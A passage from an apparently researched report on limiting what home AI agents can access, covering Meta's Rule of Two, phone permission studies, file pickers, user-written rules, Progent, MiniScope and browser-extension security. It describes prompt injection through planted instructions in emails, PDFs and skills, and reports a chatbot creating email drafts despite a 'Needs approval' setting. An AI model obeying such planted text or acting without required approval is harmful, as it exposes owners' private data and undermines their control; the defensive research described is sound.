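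Meta turned a similar idea into a design rule, the "Agents Rule of Two", in October 2025. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of three properties: exposure to strangers' text, access to private data, and the power to change things or send information. An agent that needs all three shouldn't work unsupervised. The first two properties match Willison's, but his third covers only sending information. The difference matters at home because an agent that can delete emails but not send them avoids the trifecta, yet a stranger's message could still make it empty the inbox. Willison objected to Meta's labelling an agent as safe when it reads strangers' text and can make changes but has no access to private data, because that combination can still do harm.

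Suppose an owner wants a weekly list of unpaid invoices from their inbox. A stranger sends what looks like an invoice, with a hidden instruction to forward the latest bank statement to an outside address. The inbox contains both the private data and the stranger's text, so the easiest thing to remove is the channel outward:

1. The owner connects the mail account with a read-only token.
2. The owner turns off the agent's web and shell tools for this job.
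3. The owner allows the agent to send its list only to the owner's own chat.

The agent may still follow the hidden instruction, but it has no tool that could forward the statement. It might return a wrong list, or include a link whose address could carry data to whoever runs the site if the owner clicks it. The read-only token also prevents deletions, so this setup satisfies Meta's rule as well as Willison's, but the owner has to write any payment reminders personally.

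Splitting work into separate sessions is less reliable with OpenClaw because an instruction planted in its saved memories carries over between sessions. The owner would need a separate installation, with its own memory, for each job. Both rules also address only the risk from attackers.

### When limits get in the way

Critics often object that a tight sandbox makes the agent useless, so people switch it off. Zhong and colleagues' reports support this, since repeated offers to rerun failed commands pushed users to disable the sandbox entirely. In posts quoted by Tsai (2026) in *System & App Protection Override*, OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, complains that he asked for fewer permission alerts and got new ones in macOS 27.3, and that he can't leave an agent to work unattended even on a Mac with no data to protect. Viticci (2026), in *macOS 27.3’s Full Disk Access Changes Are Better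 Than I Feared*, expects experienced users to click through the warnings. He also has some sympathy with the suspicion that the warnings serve Apple's interests, because its Siri AI has comparable access without the same permission screens.

The objection applies most to limits that keep interrupting the user, such as a sandbox around one project folder. A virtual machine or second account that holds only copies of the files needed for the job interrupts much less. The agent can install programs and make mistakes there without being able to reach the originals, so the user has little reason to turn the protection off. Limits can also make people more willing to use agents. Viticci suggests that users who distrust an AI company may try its agent if they can restrict it to a few folders.

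For most hobbyists, giving the agent broad permissions in an isolated environment with nothing irreplaceable in it is a better starting point than giving it narrow permissions over their real files. This doesn't work for an agent that manages the owner's inbox, because a copy of the inbox would be no use. In that case the owner has to rely on the mail account's permissions, and can start with read-only access and let the agent move messages only if it proves useful without that right.

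## When to grant access and for how long: evidence from phones

An owner who gives an agent read-only access to an inbox has decided what the agent can do there, but not for how long. Most desktop permissions last until someone removes them. Phone permissions once worked the same way, but Google and Apple have since moved requests closer to the moment of use and shortened how long access lasts. Researchers have studied how people reacted to several of these changes.

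The dates below are mostly for Android. Apple introduced some of the same options earlier.

| Type of grant | Where it appeared | Problem it addressed | Problem it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything at installation | Android up to version 5.1 | Users had no way to know what an app could reach | They had to accept the whole list or give up the app |
| Prompt at first use | iPhones by 2012, Android 6 in 2015 | Users had to decide before seeing the app work | One answer covers every later use |
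| Only while using the app | Android 10 in 2019, for location | Apps collected data in the background | Access returns whenever the app is open |
| Only this time | Android 11 in 2020, for location, microphone and camera | A single need led to lasting access | More prompts |
| Automatic removal | Android 11, for apps left unused for months | Users forgot old permissions | Apps in regular use keep everything |
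| Picker for single items | iOS 14 in 2020, Android 13 in 2022, for photos | Sharing one picture exposed the whole library | It can't help an app that has to search |

### Lists at installation

Early Android showed a list of permissions before each installation, and the user had to accept all of them or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, tested whether the list informed users. They surveyed 308 Android users online and watched 25 others find and install an app on their own phones. In both groups, 17% looked at the permissions. In the laboratory, another 42% knew about the list but ignored it, and the remaining 42% had never noticed it.

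Reading the list would not have helped most of them. Of 302 people who answered three questions about what particular permissions allow, eight got all three right. The marking was strict, since a correct answer had to include every right option and no wrong ones, and about half of the answers contained at least one right option. But the laboratory participants also did badly on a simpler question. After looking at the permissions of an app they already used, nine of the 25 correctly said whether it could send text messages without their knowledge, which is no better than guessing.

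Permission lists are confusing partly because they show only what an app can do. To work out that an app can't send texts, a user has to know that Android has a separate permission for texting and notice that it is missing. An agent's settings page can cause the same confusion. An owner who reads "Can access Documents" can't tell whether the agent can delete the files there.

### What happens after the first yes

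A prompt at first use appears when the user can at least see what the app is doing, but the answer then applies to every later use, even in quite different circumstances. For *Android Permissions Remystified* (2015), Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues gave 36 people modified Android phones to use for a week and recorded 27 million requests for protected resources. In 75% of cases the user had no sign that the app was running, and in 60% the screen was off.

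Most of the hidden requests were routine, such as checking for an internet connection. But apps also made requests involving location, text messages or browser history about once every 20 seconds per person, too often for anyone to answer a prompt each time.

At the end of the week, the researchers showed participants screenshots from moments when an app had made one of these sensitive requests. Participants would have blocked 35% of the 423 requests, and 30 of the 36 people would have blocked at least one. The most common reason, given for 53% of the refusals, was that the app didn't seem to need the data for its function. People would have blocked 29% of requests from apps they could see and 43% of requests from apps they couldn't see.

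These results fit the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that a flow of information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of its setting, regardless of prior consent. A person may be happy for a map app to use their location during a drive but object if the app uses it overnight. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android* therefore recommends separate authorisation for background use.

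*The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions* (Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues, 2017), a follow-up by the same research group, studied 131 people for about a month. Once a day, participants answered a prompt on their phones about whether they would have allowed something an app had just done. They would have refused 60% of the 4,224 requests. The researchers then calculated how often different permission systems would have matched these answers. Granting everything at installation matched 25% of the time, and asking at first use matched 84%.

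The 84% figure combines two groups of participants. Just over half were "defaulters", who allowed nearly everything or refused nearly everything, so their first answer predicted the rest 93% of the time. The others, whom the researchers called "contextuals", varied their answers with the situation, and their first answer predicted the rest only 64% of the time.

To see whether software could learn these preferences and stop asking, the researchers trained a classifier on details such as which app was on the screen, whether the requesting app was visible, and how the user had answered before. After 12 prompts, its median accuracy was 96.8%, but more than half the participants were defaulters, who are easy to predict. For contextuals, the classifier made 43% fewer errors than asking at first use, but still got roughly one decision in five wrong. The researchers also assumed that no app would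 try to fool the classifier, which isn't a safe assumption for an agent that reads strangers' emails.

### Decisions that had consequences

In both of these studies the answers were hypothetical, because a refusal blocked nothing. Cao, Xia and colleagues (2021) recorded real decisions in *A Large Scale Study of User Behavior, Expectations and Engagement*. For 30 days, 1,719 participants in ten countries ran a research app on their own phones that logged each permission they granted or denied. They denied 16.7% of about 36,000 requests.

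This is far below 60%, but the two figures measure different things. The daily questions in the earlier study were mostly about accesses that apps make very often, and refusing had no downside. In the later study, refusing could disable a feature the person wanted. Cao and colleagues' participants may also have been less wary than most people, since they had agreed to let a research app monitor their phones. An owner who has just given an agent a job is in a similar position to a phone user who wants a feature, and will probably refuse less often than surveys suggest.

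People also denied unexpected requests more often than expected ones (26.9% against 12.2%). They denied fewer requests when the app gave an explanation (7.1%, against 15.4% without one), but this comparison is unreliable because it leaves out people who pressed "Not now" on the app's own explanation screen and so never reached the Android prompt. The researchers found 540 such refusals, compared with 1,804 explanations that led to a recorded decision. Counting the refusals as denials could shrink the effect or even reverse it.

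The results on duration are more useful for agents. After 24% of grants, participants said they would rather have given the permission temporarily. Android 10 added an "only while using" option to the location prompt, and two thirds of the people who granted access chose it. The denial rate for location was about the same on Android 10 (17%) as on earlier versions (15%), so the new option seems mainly to have replaced permanent grants. Only about 11% of participants had Android 10, and the option covered only location, but the result suggests that many people give permanent access because the prompt has no shorter option.

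### Choosing the file is the grant

A prompt asks the user to confirm something they may already have made clear. Someone who presses a camera button, for example, wants the app to take a picture. *User-Driven Access Control* (Roesner, Kohno and colleagues, 2012) proposed using such actions as the permission. In this design, the app leaves a space on its screen and the operating system draws the button there. Pressing the button grants exactly the access it describes.

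A system can grant access for one use, for a session such as a video recording, on a schedule, or permanently. In a study of 100 popular Android apps, 62% of the 143 kinds of access observed followed directly from something the user did. By the researchers' count, only five apps needed permanent access to anything, but Android at the time gave it to all 100.

For files, the button opens a picker. Suppose an owner wants a summary of one tax return, and the agent runs in a sandbox that contains none of the owner's files:

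1. The owner presses "add a file" in the agent's window, and the operating system opens the picker.
2. The picker shows the owner's folders. The agent receives nothing yet, not even the file names.
3. The owner selects the tax return. This tells the agent which document to summarise and also gives it permission to read that document, so no prompt is necessary.
4. The system places a copy of the file in the sandbox. The agent can't change the original.
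5. The agent writes the summary. If it needs the previous year's return for comparison, it has to ask, and the owner can pick that file too or decline.
6. When the task ends, the harness deletes the copy.

Giving the agent access to the Documents folder would have produced the same summary, but would also have exposed every other file there for as long as the permission lasted. With the picker, an instruction hidden in the PDF can't make the agent open the owner's bank statements, because they aren't in the sandbox.

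This protection disappears if the agent also has a shell running with the owner's rights, since it can then open any file without the picker. The picker must also ignore clicks that the agent makes, or an agent that controls the mouse might approve its own request. Roesner and colleagues required the system to accept only input from a real mouse, keyboard or touchscreen. They also required it to activate a button only after the button had been fully visible for a fifth of a second, so that an app couldn't make one appear just as the user was about to tap.

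Their design doesn't restrict what an app does with the data it receives. The agent could still send the tax return elsewhere if it has a network connection.

Pickers also work poorly when the agent's job is to find a file. An owner who has lost a tax return, for example, can't select it. The nearest equivalent is for the owner to pick a folder and give the agent read-only access to it for that session.

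### When to ask at all

No single type of grant works for everything. In the same year, a team with several of the same members as the installation study proposed choosing one for each permission separately. Felt, Egelman and colleagues (2012), in *How to Ask For Permission*, start from the premise that attention is scarce and that repeated prompts teach people to click through them. Their procedure tries the least demanding option first:

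1. If the user can easily undo the action, or if abuse would only be annoying, grant it automatically. The system should record which app was responsible, so the user can reverse the change or remove the app.
2. Otherwise, if the user starts the action or can edit it, use a trusted control, meaning one that the operating system draws. It might be a picker, a send button, or a screen for reviewing a calendar entry before the app adds it.
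3. If neither applies, show a prompt when the app needs the permission.
4. If the action has to work when the user isn't there to approve it, get approval at installation.

The researchers applied this to 83 smartphone permissions. They assigned 55% to automatic grants, 23% to trusted controls, 16% to prompts and 6% to installation. They then examined 20 popular free iPhone apps and estimated that users would see an average of one prompt for every four apps. This suggests that few prompts might be enough, but nobody tested the full system on users, so it doesn't show that people would handle those prompts well.

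For a home agent, the first step means that the number of prompts depends on how well the agent's actions can be undone. The agent can rename a thousand photographs without a prompt only if the harness has kept the old names. It can never read a private document on this basis, because nobody can undo a disclosure. Sending an email fits the second step, since the owner can edit the draft and press send. A weekly backup at three in the morning needs approval in advance, but the owner can give it when scheduling the backup, since its purpose is clear then, rather than when installing the agent.

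Felt and colleagues also advise against offering two routes to the same permission. An Android app could send a text through the system's own message screen, which needed no permission, or request a general right to send texts. Developers often chose the general right for reasons unrelated to what the app needed. An agent that has both a file picker and unrestricted file access creates the same problem, because the model can take whichever route is easier.

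### Where the comparison with phones breaks down

The participants who refused access because the app didn't need it were judging by the app's purpose. One wondered why an alarm clock needed to know their location. An agent's needs change with each task, so its owner can only compare a request with the current task.

An owner who has just typed "summarise my tax return" can judge a permission request against that task, which is a clearer standard than most phone users have. But the agent often discovers what access it needs partway through the task, when the owner may be busy or asleep, and the reason for the request may depend on steps the owner never saw.

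Other people's experience also helps less with agents than with phone apps. Felt and colleagues found that about 20% of their laboratory participants both knew about permissions and understood them reasonably well, and suggested that this minority could protect everyone else by writing reviews. This can work because everybody installs the same app, which also lets app stores examine it. An agent's behaviour depends on the owner's request and on whatever it reads during the task, so even many good reviews are weak evidence of what it will do with one person's folder.

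A folder grant also allows more kinds of action than a typical phone permission. Microphone access allows little besides recording, but folder access often lets an agent delete files as well as read them. If the owner approves access for a summary and the system remembers the answer, that approval may later let the agent delete the files. On phones, people's answers at first use were a poor guide to their later answers if their decisions depended on context, and agents add more contexts.

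"Only while using the app" is also hard to apply to agents. An app on a phone's screen usually has the user's attention, but an agent often works unwatched, so the closest equivalent is access that lasts only while a particular task is running.

The phone studies were mainly about privacy, and a shorter grant does less to prevent damage. The script in the reported loss of 48,000 files ran for 103 seconds, so access that expired after five minutes would not have stopped it. Expiry protects against harm from later tasks, forgotten permissions and instructions that arrive after the job is done, but not against a mistake in the job itself, which calls for a narrower grant or a backup.

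### Grants that end

The best-supported lesson for agents is to tie access to the task. Phone users chose shorter grants when prompts offered them, and most of the app functions that Roesner and colleagues examined didn't need permanent access. A harness could offer access "for this task" by default and require an extra step to make it permanent. Recurring jobs need longer grants, but a weekly invoice summary could still be limited to one folder, with access only while it runs and an expiry date after which the owner has to renew the grant. Three months would be a reasonable starting period, although no study in this area has tested a particular period for agents.

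Showing when access is used is worthwhile if the indicator covers every route to the data. In the 2015 study by Wijesekera and colleagues, Android's location icon appeared for only 0.04% of location requests, because apps mostly inferred location from sources that didn't trigger it, such as nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi networks. An agent's activity display would have a similar gap if it listed files opened with the built-in tools but omitted those opened by shell commands. A list of what the agent can currently access is more reliable, and the owner can check it without following every action.

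Owners should be able to revoke access in one step, even while a task is running. When Cao and colleagues asked people why they had denied a permission, the most common answer, at 27%, was that they could always grant it later. Easy reversal may therefore help people start with less access as well as withdraw it. In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) reviewed 21 proposed permission systems for agents and found only six that clearly let users change or revoke a permission afterwards, two of them only between sessions. They also found no way within Claude Cowork, a commercial product from Anthropic, to withdraw an existing session's access to a folder.

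Revoking access stops future reading but doesn't remove what the agent has already read. Its saved memories and the conversation history may still contain figures from the tax return. After a sensitive task, the owner should delete those too.

Owners who give the agent copies of files through a shared folder can get some of the same effect by emptying that folder after each task. Access then ends with the task without relying on the harness to enforce it, but they have to remember to empty the folder.

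## Rules the user sets in advance

A standing rule can allow or block later actions without any effort from the owner. This is useful on a home computer, where the owner may be asleep or at work when the agent needs permission. But the owner has to write the rule before knowing which actions it will apply to, and people tend to put the decision off or make the rule far too broad.

### What a rule contains

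A rule sets the answer for certain actions, usually allow, ask or never. The simplest rules match a whole tool, such as the one that sends email. Narrower rules also match the tool's arguments, the details the model fills in for each call, such as a message's recipient, a payment's amount or a file's path. A "never" on the email tool would block all email, including invoices, while a rule about recipients can let the agent email only the accountant. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds limits on how much of a tool's output goes back to the model and how much authority an agent can pass on to a helper agent.

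Rules can also match a consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, whichever tool causes it. These are the easiest rules for a non-programmer to understand, but something has to sort the tools into categories. Yan built a classifier for this with Claude Sonnet 5 and tested it on 120 tools that three people had labelled by hand. Many of the tools were deliberately ambiguous. When Yan simulated a "never" rule for each category, the classifier missed 14% of the tools the rule should have stopped. It reads a tool's description rather than the individual call, so it can't distinguish a harmless shell command from a destructive one. Yan considers it too unreliable to be a security boundary on its own.

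Sometimes two rules match the same action, and sometimes none does. In Yan's prototype the most restrictive answer wins, and an action that matches no rule produces a prompt. Suppose an owner's harness follows the same two conventions, and the owner writes these rules for tidying downloads and emailing invoices:

| What the rule matches | Answer |
|---|---|
| Reading or moving files in Downloads | Allow |
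| Emailing the accountant | Allow |
| Deleting any file | Ask |
| Opening or attaching anything from the Taxes folder | Never |

The agent then requests five actions:

1. It moves an invoice into a new folder inside Downloads. The Downloads rule allows this, so the owner sees no prompt.
2. It emails the invoice to the accountant, which the recipient rule allows.
3. It tries to send the accountant last year's tax return as well. The recipient rule allows the email but the Taxes rule forbids the attachment, so the harness blocks it.
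4. It asks to delete what looks like a duplicate invoice. The owner gets a prompt and has to check whether the two files really are the same.
5. It asks to run a short Python script that will rename everything else. No rule covers scripts, so the owner gets another prompt. If the owner approves, the script can open the Taxes folder despite the "never", unless something outside the harness enforces that rule too.

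Another program might treat the same rules differently. Some programs block any action that matches no rule, so the script would never run. In the simplified interface Yan used for an experiment, unmatched actions ran automatically. Programs also differ when rules conflict. If an owner forbids Documents but allows the Invoices folder inside it, a program that follows the most restrictive rule will block access to the invoices, while one that follows the most specific rule will allow it. It is worth testing both cases with an unimportant file before relying on a rule.

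### Rules that follow the file

To keep the Python script out of the Taxes folder, a rule has to apply to the files themselves rather than to the command. YoloFS, the experimental file system that Zhong and colleagues built, puts the rules between the agent and the disk. Whatever command the agent runs, YoloFS checks each file that the command tries to open or change. Every path has one of five policies:

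| Policy | Reading a file or running it | Changing it |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Yes | Yes |
| write-ask | Yes | Asks the owner |
| read-only | Yes | No |
| ask | Asks the owner | Asks the owner |
| deny | No | No |

A folder's policy applies to everything inside it, unless a more specific rule overrides it. A user could set the home folder to "ask", Photos to "read-only" and one album inside Photos to "allow". The agent can then view every photo but edit only that album, and it needs permission for anything else in the home folder.

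The owner doesn't have to decide on every folder in advance. When a command reaches a file whose policy is "ask", YoloFS pauses the command and shows the owner the path, the kind of access and the name of the program. The owner can answer for that one access or turn the answer into a rule. If the owner doesn't answer in time, YoloFS denies access. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the rules develop as the agent works. A changed rule takes effect at the next access, without restarting the agent. The agent can't edit the rules or approve its own requests, because YoloFS rejects commands to do either from inside the agent's enclosure.

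To find out whether this reduces interruptions, the researchers ran 112 tasks, each a single operation such as copying or deleting a file inside or outside the project folder. A test program stood in for the user and chose "allow" and "don't ask again" whenever those options were available. Claude Code and Copilot used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Codex used GPT-5.3-Codex, and Gemini CLI used a preview of Gemini 3 Flash. Newer models now outperform all three.

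| Agent | User interactions per task | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0.4 | 99% |
| Claude Code alone | 0.9 | 98% |
| Codex | 0.4 | 100% |
| Copilot CLI | 1.3 | 96% |
| Gemini CLI | 2.2 | 75% |

Most of the reduction in prompts came from the project folder, where plain Claude Code prompted the user 0.8 times per task and YoloFS never did, because it stages changes there until the user accepts them. Outside the project, the difference was small (0.9 prompts per task for YoloFS and 1.1 for Claude Code). The gap may be narrower in ordinary use, because the researchers told every agent to use shell commands, which usually trigger a permission prompt in Claude Code. The simulated user also approved every request, so the test measures how often people would be interrupted but not how well they would decide.

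A file path is a better basis for a lasting rule than a command. When the researchers asked Codex to replace one word in a file, it wrote a long script around sed, a standard text-editing program, and offered not to ask again about "sed -i". Accepting would have let Codex use sed to edit any file without asking. A rule for the exact script would have been of little use, because Codex was unlikely to write the same script twice.

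For now, YoloFS runs only on Linux and suits people who are comfortable with the command line. It also covers only files, so an owner still needs other rules for email and payments.

### Most people choose "ask"

In August 2026, Yan tested whether ordinary users protect themselves better by writing rules. The participants were 113 people in the United States who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions for three jobs: sorting email, getting to the airport and planning a trip. Eleven were necessary for these jobs, and the other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

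One group approved or denied every action. A second group saw only the ten actions a model had flagged for review, which included all seven cases of overreach. The third group first chose allow, ask or never for four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and access to private information. Five harmless actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, fell outside the categories and ran automatically.

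| | Approve every action | Model picks what to show | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Total time, including setup | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |
| Approval rate when asked about overreach | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |

After statistical adjustment, people who set rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those who were asked to approve every action (95% confidence interval: 8.1 to 32.1). They blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but this difference was not reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules cut prompts by about 40% compared with asking for approval of every action, but did not reliably save time.

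The rules protected so little because most of them only postponed the decision. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and 16 of the 35 people chose it for all four categories. When the agent later asked for permission, they usually said yes. Of the 148 overreaching actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 by hand, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

The clearest case is private information, where both actions were overreach and a "never" rule would have blocked them without hindering the task. Ten participants chose "never" and 23 chose "ask". When the assistant asked those 23 for permission to read private messages, 17 agreed. Participants also departed from preferences they had stated a few minutes earlier. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" to a similar example before the simulation but then set the rule to "ask". They approved the action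 in 24 of those cases.

It is less clear why people with rules approved more often than the others, who saw identical descriptions. The number of prompts can't explain it, since the group that answered the most prompts approved the least overreach. Part of the gap could come from who was asked, because people who had chosen "never" saw no prompts for that category. But 31 of the 35 people with rules had set spending to "ask", and 19 of them bought the lounge pass. Those 19 are more than half of all 35, compared with about a third of the group asked to approve every action. People who set their own rules may feel that the important protection is already in place, but the study did not test this.

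Some of these approvals may also have been sensible. Approving $12 of travel insurance counted as a failure of protection because the task hadn't called for it, even if the participant thought it was good value. The stakes were also simulated, and people might guard their own money and messages more closely. All participants had the same scripted day and four broad categories, and narrower rules might have worked better.

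Another weakness is that Yan did not assign everyone at random. Random assignment left only 16 usable participants with rules, so Yan recruited more for that group alone. The original random sample gives a similar result, a gap of 25.0 points from approving everything. Yan registered the main comparisons in advance, but worked alone and without an ethics board, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment. The experiment is good evidence that this particular way of writing rules can fail, but weaker evidence about rules in general.

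Owners should use "never" more often. They can apply it straight away to anything the agent has no foreseeable reason to do, such as opening a folder of medical letters. If a "never" rule later blocks a real job, they can change it.

### Deriving narrow rules from the task

If people won't write precise rules, software could write them for each task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model drafts rules about tools and their arguments, and an ordinary program enforces them. "Forbid" rules take priority over "allow" rules, and the program blocks any call that matches neither. In the paper's main example, the user asks the agent to do what Alice requests in an email titled "TODOs for the week".

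1. The model's first rule lets the agent search for that email and do nothing else.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent messages, posted to their account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes to allow reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting. This widens the agent's permissions, so it needs approval.
3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model restricts posting to that name. This narrows the permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.
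4. One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. No rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks the attempt. Even if the planted text fools the model into proposing such a rule, the proposal counts as widening and needs approval.
5. The agent posts the summary to the permitted Slack name.

Progent applies new rules automatically only if they allow no calls that the current rules forbid. A solver, which is a conventional program for checking logical formulas, tests this condition instead of a language model. The permissions therefore can't widen between approvals.

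On AgentDojo, a collection of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, Progent cut the attackers' success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. The agent used GPT-4o, a 2024 model that was much easier to trick than current ones. In this test, the researchers imitated a careless user by automatically approving every rule change that widened the agent's permissions, so the low rate doesn't depend on an attentive owner. The initial rules alone brought the rate down to 2.5%. When a person reviewed the initial rules and every change that widened permissions, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes widened permissions, which suggests that owners would not get many prompts.

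Progent can't stop harmful actions that the rules allow. The agent in the example could still post a misleading summary, since posting to that Slack name is part of the job. A vague request also leads to loose rules. The approach works best with tools that keep the recipient or the amount in a separate field. A shell command is one line of text that can do almost anything, so rules about it probably have the same weakness as command filters.

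*MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates which permissions an agent needs for online accounts, without using a language model for that step. Services such as Gmail bundle actions into permissions, and the same action often belongs to several permissions. MiniScope finds the set of permissions that covers every action in the agent's plan with the smallest total weight, where a permission's weight is the number of different actions it allows. Formally, it minimises the sum of weight(v) · x_v, where x_v is 1 if permission v is selected and 0 if not. The user can then allow the selected permissions always, once or for the current session, or refuse them.

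Counting actions is a crude way to measure risk, since reading an entire mailbox may be a single action. There may also be no single smallest set of permissions for a job, because two sets can each be enough without either containing the other. For example, one may expose more messages while the other allows more kinds of change. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost formula to choose between such sets. The owner may care about the difference even if the formula rates them equally.

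The calculation is still useful for checking existing products. Zhu and colleagues applied it to the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services and found six that requested more permissions than their advertised functions needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only to read messages but requested permission to change and delete them. The companies may have corrected these requests since 2025, but an owner who wants a read-only connection is safer checking the mail provider's consent page than relying on the description in the agent's menu.

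### What the products offer

Michael and Roesner compared 21 such research proposals with five commercial agents in mid-2026. They checked the proposals for three qualities: little work for the user, rules with a precise formal meaning, and enforcement that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. Each quality was present in about half of the proposals, but none fully combined all three. Two proposals learned rules from the user's answers and gave the user no way to prevent or reverse this.

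The commercial agents were better at letting people change their settings, but tended to either ask for approval constantly or let a model decide. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required approval for every action its permissions covered, and users could not grant it in advance. Its agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, offered no permission settings and could open Gmail without the approval that chat mode required.

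Some settings did not do what their names suggested. The Claude chatbot let users set each tool to "Always allow", "Needs approval" or "Blocked", but it sometimes created an email draft without asking even when "Needs approval" was selected. Michael and Roesner reproduced this at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. A draft does little harm, but the user had asked for a prompt, and could only be sure of preventing unapproved drafts by blocking the tool.

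Claude Cowork users couldn't withdraw folder access from an existing session. They could start a new session without the old permissions, but the old one stayed in the app's history and regained its access when reopened. The researchers found no permanent way to revoke this access except by uninstalling the app or through the operating system, where it offered a way. They could only observe the products from outside, and companies update them often, so particular faults may no longer exist. Reopening an old conversation and asking the agent to use a revoked permission is a quick test, and more reliable than checking the menu.

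### How rules widen

Users usually create rules while answering permission prompts. A user who is tired of approving Python scripts might click "don't ask again" on a prompt about renaming invoices, and the harness may save a rule that allows every Python command. Because a Python script can delete files or send them over the internet, that rule in effect allows everything. Allowing every Node command creates the same problem, since Node also runs scripts.

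Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands. Five per cent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had a rule allowing a program such as Python or Node, which amounts to nearly the same thing. It is unclear whether these two percentages are of all active users or only of those with rules, so either about half or about a quarter of active users had effectively removed the limit on shell commands.

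Sixty-two per cent of users had also turned prompts off more directly, either by using bypass mode, in which Claude Code runs actions without asking, or by clicking "don't ask again" for a shell command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. These users are mostly programmers, and some may work in containers where bypassing prompts is reasonable. Anthropic published the figures to support its switch to automated review, so it had a reason to stress the failings of manual rules. Even so, people who know less about shell commands seem unlikely to write narrower rules for them.

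Claude Code now ignores allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code while its automated review is on. The rules stay in the settings and apply again as soon as the user switches to another mode, so an owner who once allowed all Python commands should remove that rule.

Deleting a rule doesn't necessarily end the access it granted, because another rule may still allow it. *AC4A* (2026), which describes a research system for agent permissions, gives the example of overlapping grants to a calendar. Such overlaps are easier to notice in a short list of rules. Yan suggests that a harness could also propose narrower rules. For example, after the owner approves several emails to the same person, it could offer to allow emails to that recipient and keep asking about new ones. Until harnesses do this reliably, the owner can choose "allow once" for anything that involves a script, and save "don't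 ask again" for prompts that name a particular folder or recipient.

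## Skills and plug-ins: evidence from browser extensions

A skill is an add-on, often written by a stranger, that gives the agent new instructions, code or tools. An OpenClaw skill has no permissions of its own and uses the agent's. If the agent can read the owner's mail, a meal-planning skill can make it do so. Similarly, a rule that lets the agent email the owner's accountant applies no matter who wrote the instructions for the email, so it also covers emails that a skill tells the agent to send.

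Browser extensions raised the same problem years earlier. An extension such as an ad blocker or a grammar checker runs inside the pages the user visits. Once the user has signed in to a bank, an extension with access to the page can read the balance without knowing the password.

Add-ons cause harm in three ways, which call for different defences. Some authors intend harm from the start, and the best time to stop them is before anyone installs their add-ons. Others are honest but make a mistake that lets an attacker take over the add-on, in which case limits on the add-on also limit the attacker. Sometimes an author sells a good add-on or has their account hijacked, and whoever gains control sends every user a harmful update. A check at installation can't catch this because the add-on was harmless then.

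### How Chrome limits extensions

In 2010, Firefox extensions ran with the user's full privileges and could read any file or start any program, much like a skill on an unrestricted agent today. Barth, Saxena and Boodman (2010), in *Protecting Browsers from Extension Vulnerabilities*, examined 25 popular ones and found that 88% needed less than this. Taking the excess away was difficult, because 76% used more powerful browser functions than their job required. The researchers proposed a new design, which Google adopted for Chrome. It has three parts:

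1. **Declared permissions.** Each extension comes with a manifest, a file that lists the browser functions and websites it needs. An attacker who takes over the extension gets only what is on the list.
2. **Separated components.** One part of the extension, the content script, works inside web pages and has almost no privileges. Another part, the core, holds the permissions and stays away from the pages. The two communicate by messages.
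3. **Isolation from the page.** A content script and a web page can both change what the page displays, but neither can reach the other's functions or variables. This makes it hard for a malicious page to tamper with the script.

In *An Evaluation of the Google Chrome Extension Security Architecture* (2012), Carlini, Felt and Wagner tested how well this worked. They reviewed 100 extensions, half of them the most popular and half chosen at random, and built attacks to confirm each flaw. They found 70 flaws in 40 extensions. The popular extensions were no safer than the random ones, accounting for 22 of the 40.

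Isolation worked best, and only three extensions had a flaw in the content script. Separation was less reliable because developers could undo it. In 23 of the 61 extensions with sound content scripts, the core accepted messages that would have let a hijacked script use some or all of the core's powers. AdBlock's core, for example, would run any code the script sent.

Declared permissions limited the damage in about half of the serious cases. In 27 extensions, an attacker could take over the core, which without permission limits would have given access to everything the browser could do. With those limits, 12 of the 27 still exposed every website the user visited. The other 15 exposed less, and four of them exposed nothing.

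Most extension developers were not security experts, and 31 of the 100 extensions had a flaw that two simple coding habits would have prevented. Carlini and colleagues therefore wanted compulsory rules. They calculated that banning two unsafe practices would have removed 47 of the 50 flaws in extension cores. Google later adopted some rules of this kind. Skill authors are unlikely to be more careful on average, so a harness shouldn't let them decide whether their skills run with limits.

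The study excluded malicious extensions. Permissions protect users much less from these, because a malicious author can request everything and hope that users accept. Like early Android, Chrome lists the permissions at installation, when few people can judge them.

### Harmful extensions and hostile updates

Google reviews extensions before publication, but many harmful ones get through. *What is in the Chrome Web Store?* (Hsu, Tran and Fass, 2024) identifies 10,426 extensions containing malware among those Google removed between July 2020 and May 2023. About 280 million users had installed them, and another 66 million had extensions that broke the store's policies or had known security flaws. These totals probably count some people more than once, because they add up the users of each extension. The problem has continued. *Researchers Uncover 319 Chrome Extensions Hijacking Search Traffic*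 (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes a group of extensions, installed 13.4 million times, that sent people's searches through their operators' servers.

QuickLens, an extension for searching with images, had only about 7,000 users, but its takeover is unusually well documented. The Hacker News (2026) gives this sequence:

1. The developer published QuickLens in October 2025 and offered it for sale two days later.
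2. On February 1, 2026, the store listing changed to a new owner.
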